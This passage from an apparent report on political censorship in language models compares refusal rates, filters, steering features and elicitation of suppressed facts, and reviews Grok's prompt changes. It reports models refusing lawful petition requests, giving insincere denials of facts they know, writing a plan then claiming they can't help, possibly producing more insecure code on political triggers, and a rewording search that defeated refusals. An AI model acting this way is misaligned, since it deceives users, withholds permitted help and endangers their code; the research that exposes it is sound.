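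Falsehoods separated the Chinese models from the foreign ones less clearly than refusals did. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, but the rate was 8% for both BaiChuan and ChatGLM, within the foreign models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Training may have instilled this answer, or the model may have guessed because its training data contained almost nothing about him.

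Liu, Yu and colleagues gave models lawful, nonviolent requests that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused them in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US-developed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
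| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels for the same petition in a Chinese city.

The second row is surprising because no Chinese regulator supervises the American models. They may have learned from their training text to treat Chinese politics as sensitive, or they may be cautious because organizing a petition in China can put someone in danger. Whatever the reason, part of the pattern in the first row may also have arisen without censorship.

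The gap between requests set in China and those set abroad was about 20 points in Chinese, compared with 62 in English. Part of the reason is that the models deflected more in Chinese, redirecting the user or hedging heavily without openly refusing. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, but not to the English level. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore underestimate the control in the language that most Chinese users speak.

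Averages over many subjects can hide censorship. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked DeepSeek from July to September 2025 over a broad range of social issues and found that it refused only 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The refusals were concentrated on Chinese topics, such as the persecution of intellectuals. So a widely used model can refuse mostly on particular political topics, even if models use a shared mechanism for refusing.

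### Filter, post-training or pretraining text

These figures don't show how the developers achieved the result. The CAC's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, credits methods other than post-training. BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and two other companies improved the systems that recognize and block sensitive content.

Some of the blocking clearly happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested 646 sensitive topics on DeepSeek's hosted service in early 2025, and some returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues count similar blocks on Alibaba's Qwen platform as refusals, so their 86.1% figure combines the behavior of the models and the platforms. The lower figure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, doesn't isolate the platforms' share because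 it averages a small Qwen model with a small Llama model.

Other evidence shows that at least part of the line is in the model's weights. The security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 directly from its published weights, with no filter from DeepSeek. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. In some of these cases, the model had already written a plan for the code in its reasoning before replying only that it couldn't help.

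Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a network to express the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in a common dictionary of features, with some entries reserved for each model alone. One feature found in Qwen but not Llama represented agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering with it strengthened or weakened both the censorship and the official positions in Qwen's answers. They found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had built that model on Qwen3-8B, so it hardly counts as a second case.

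Llama had a feature of its own for American exceptionalism. No law required it, and it may come from American writing in the training text. Finding such a feature in a finished model therefore doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training produced it, or whether anyone intended it.

Models made elsewhere also pick up the state's line from pretraining text. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million Chinese-language documents of this kind in CulturaX, an open training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. Research that Liu, Yu and colleagues cite found that exposure to such text can make a model describe the institutions and leaders the text promotes more favorably. But in Pan and Xu's tests, American models asked in Chinese did not behave much like Chinese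 models, so pretraining text can't be the whole explanation. Chinese developers must also be shaping their models' answers through post-training, filters or both.

### What censored models still know

If developers had removed the facts from the training text, the models could not state them under any conditions. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested whether five open-weight Chinese models could state such facts. They wrote 90 questions on 12 topics, including the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers would mention. GPT-4.1 mini supplied the facts, and a second model verified them.

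When asked directly, the three largest models (DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B) scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. All three gave much fuller and more accurate answers when the researchers changed the conditions without supplying any facts about the topics. Over ten answers to each question, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, correctly supplied 26% of the facts before fine-tuning that encouraged honesty on unrelated subjects, and 73% afterward.

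The fine-tuning data included nothing about the censored topics, so the model must have already known the additional facts. It could in principle have absorbed them from data written by a Western model, as Liu, Xu and colleagues' student models absorbed their teachers' opinions. But this is unlikely, because data written by the censored models generally worked better.

The two Qwen3 models could also recognize their own falsehoods. When they judged their earlier answers as if another system had written them, they did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini. In the terms of the massacre example, this looks like insincere denial rather than false belief. The laboratory work on false facts would also predict this for denials that contradict the pretraining text and come without a coherent invented history.

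The study's choice of questions limits how far its findings generalize. Casademunt and colleagues picked questions on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, favoring those it sometimes answered truthfully. The honesty scores are therefore worse than a typical user would see, and the set contains few facts that the model had never learned. Qwen may never have learned about other censored events. Since no intervention removed every false answer, some of the official account may also be more deeply ingrained than the rest.

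Ordinary training can weaken the censorship too. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions made the Qwen models more truthful on the sensitive questions, although honesty data worked better. Training on the same instructions with answers from DeepSeek made the models less truthful.

The evidence doesn't show that a censor's targets hold less firmly than a safety team's. Safety training also leaves dangerous knowledge in place and weakens under later fine-tuning. Nobody has compared a Chinese model's political refusals with its weapons refusals on the same set of tests.

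The closest evidence is a test by Liu, Yu and colleagues on 144 requests about authoritarian politics. An automated search for rewordings got Chinese-developed models to comply with 74.5% of the requests they had first refused in English. Claude and Gemini kept refusing much more often. Across the models, how often a model refused was almost unrelated to how well its refusals withstood rewording. These results are preliminary, and they compare developers rather than training targets. They suggest that the effort a company puts into making refusals robust matters a good deal, perhaps more than the subject of the refusal.

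### Sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's main claim is about a side effect on code security. Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the client to the system prompt, such as that it was based in Tibet or run by Uyghurs. Severe vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of the code without such details and in 27.2% of the code for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The company described this rise of eight percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, which is correct in relative terms.

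If the claim holds, it would be the first sign of emergent misalignment caused by a state's line in a widely used model. CrowdStrike suggests this explanation, saying that training the model to associate "Falun Gong" with bad things might lead it to behave badly whenever the words appear. The company says it lacks the information to establish the cause, and it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it gains from alarm about insecure AI tools.

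The statistics leave room for doubt. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of details and collected 250 answers for each. If the answers were independent, two samples of that size with the same true rate would differ by eight points about 3% of the time, so three or four of 120 comparisons should show a gap that large by chance. CrowdStrike's post describes no correction for this. But the company used the same tasks every time, which makes the comparison more sensitive than this calculation assumes. It also reports significant effects for several politically sensitive words, whereas chance would have scattered such effects among the other details too.

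CrowdStrike found that a smaller R1 model, which DeepSeek had built on Llama 70B, often showed even stronger effects than the full R1. Casademunt and colleagues left the smaller model out of their main study because it told far fewer falsehoods about censored topics. If political training caused the insecure code, the smaller model should have been less affected.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes an independent replication that tried several versions of the experiment and never produced the effect. According to the post, CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and the replicators had no background in security. Their grading also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable before they added any sensitive words, which left little room for an increase. The replication therefore doesn't refute the original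 claim. But that claim currently rests on one company's unpublished tasks and grading instructions, so it shouldn't count for much in deciding whether political targets have worse side effects than others.

### An owner's line

Uren (2025), in a Lawfare newsletter, grouped DeepSeek and Grok under a headline about models that toe the party line. Ball and Hackemann also cite Grok, noting that Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with on subjects like birth rates and left-wing violence, and that Grok's tone soon changed. But the documented changes to Grok in 2025 mostly involved its system prompt, so they mostly show the effects of prompting, while the critics' claim is about training.

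In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it and said an employee had added it without approval. On May 14, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts.

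The worst failure came in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologized and said that an update had exposed the bot for 16 hours to instructions it should not have had. Some of these instructions told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said the fault was separate from the underlying language model, but it had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check whether earlier training had made Grok more receptive to such instructions.

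*The New York Times* measured the effect of the prompts that summer by asking Grok political questions under successive published versions. By July 11, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Musk's company could shift Grok's average position within days, but it had much less control over individual answers. Similarly, training on narrow political data easily shifted a model's overall lean, but its particular opinions were hard to control.

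None of this shows how easily training would instill Musk's views, because nobody outside xAI knows how it changed the model's parameters over the same period. But the episodes show why an owner might not be content with prompts. An instruction added one day can be removed the next, users can sometimes get the model to repeat it, and a badly worded one can affect every conversation at once. In June 2025, Musk announced a plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain the model on the result. That would move the owner's line from the prompt, the cheapest and most superficial stage of control, to the training data, the most expensive one, where laboratory evidence suggests it would be easiest to instill.
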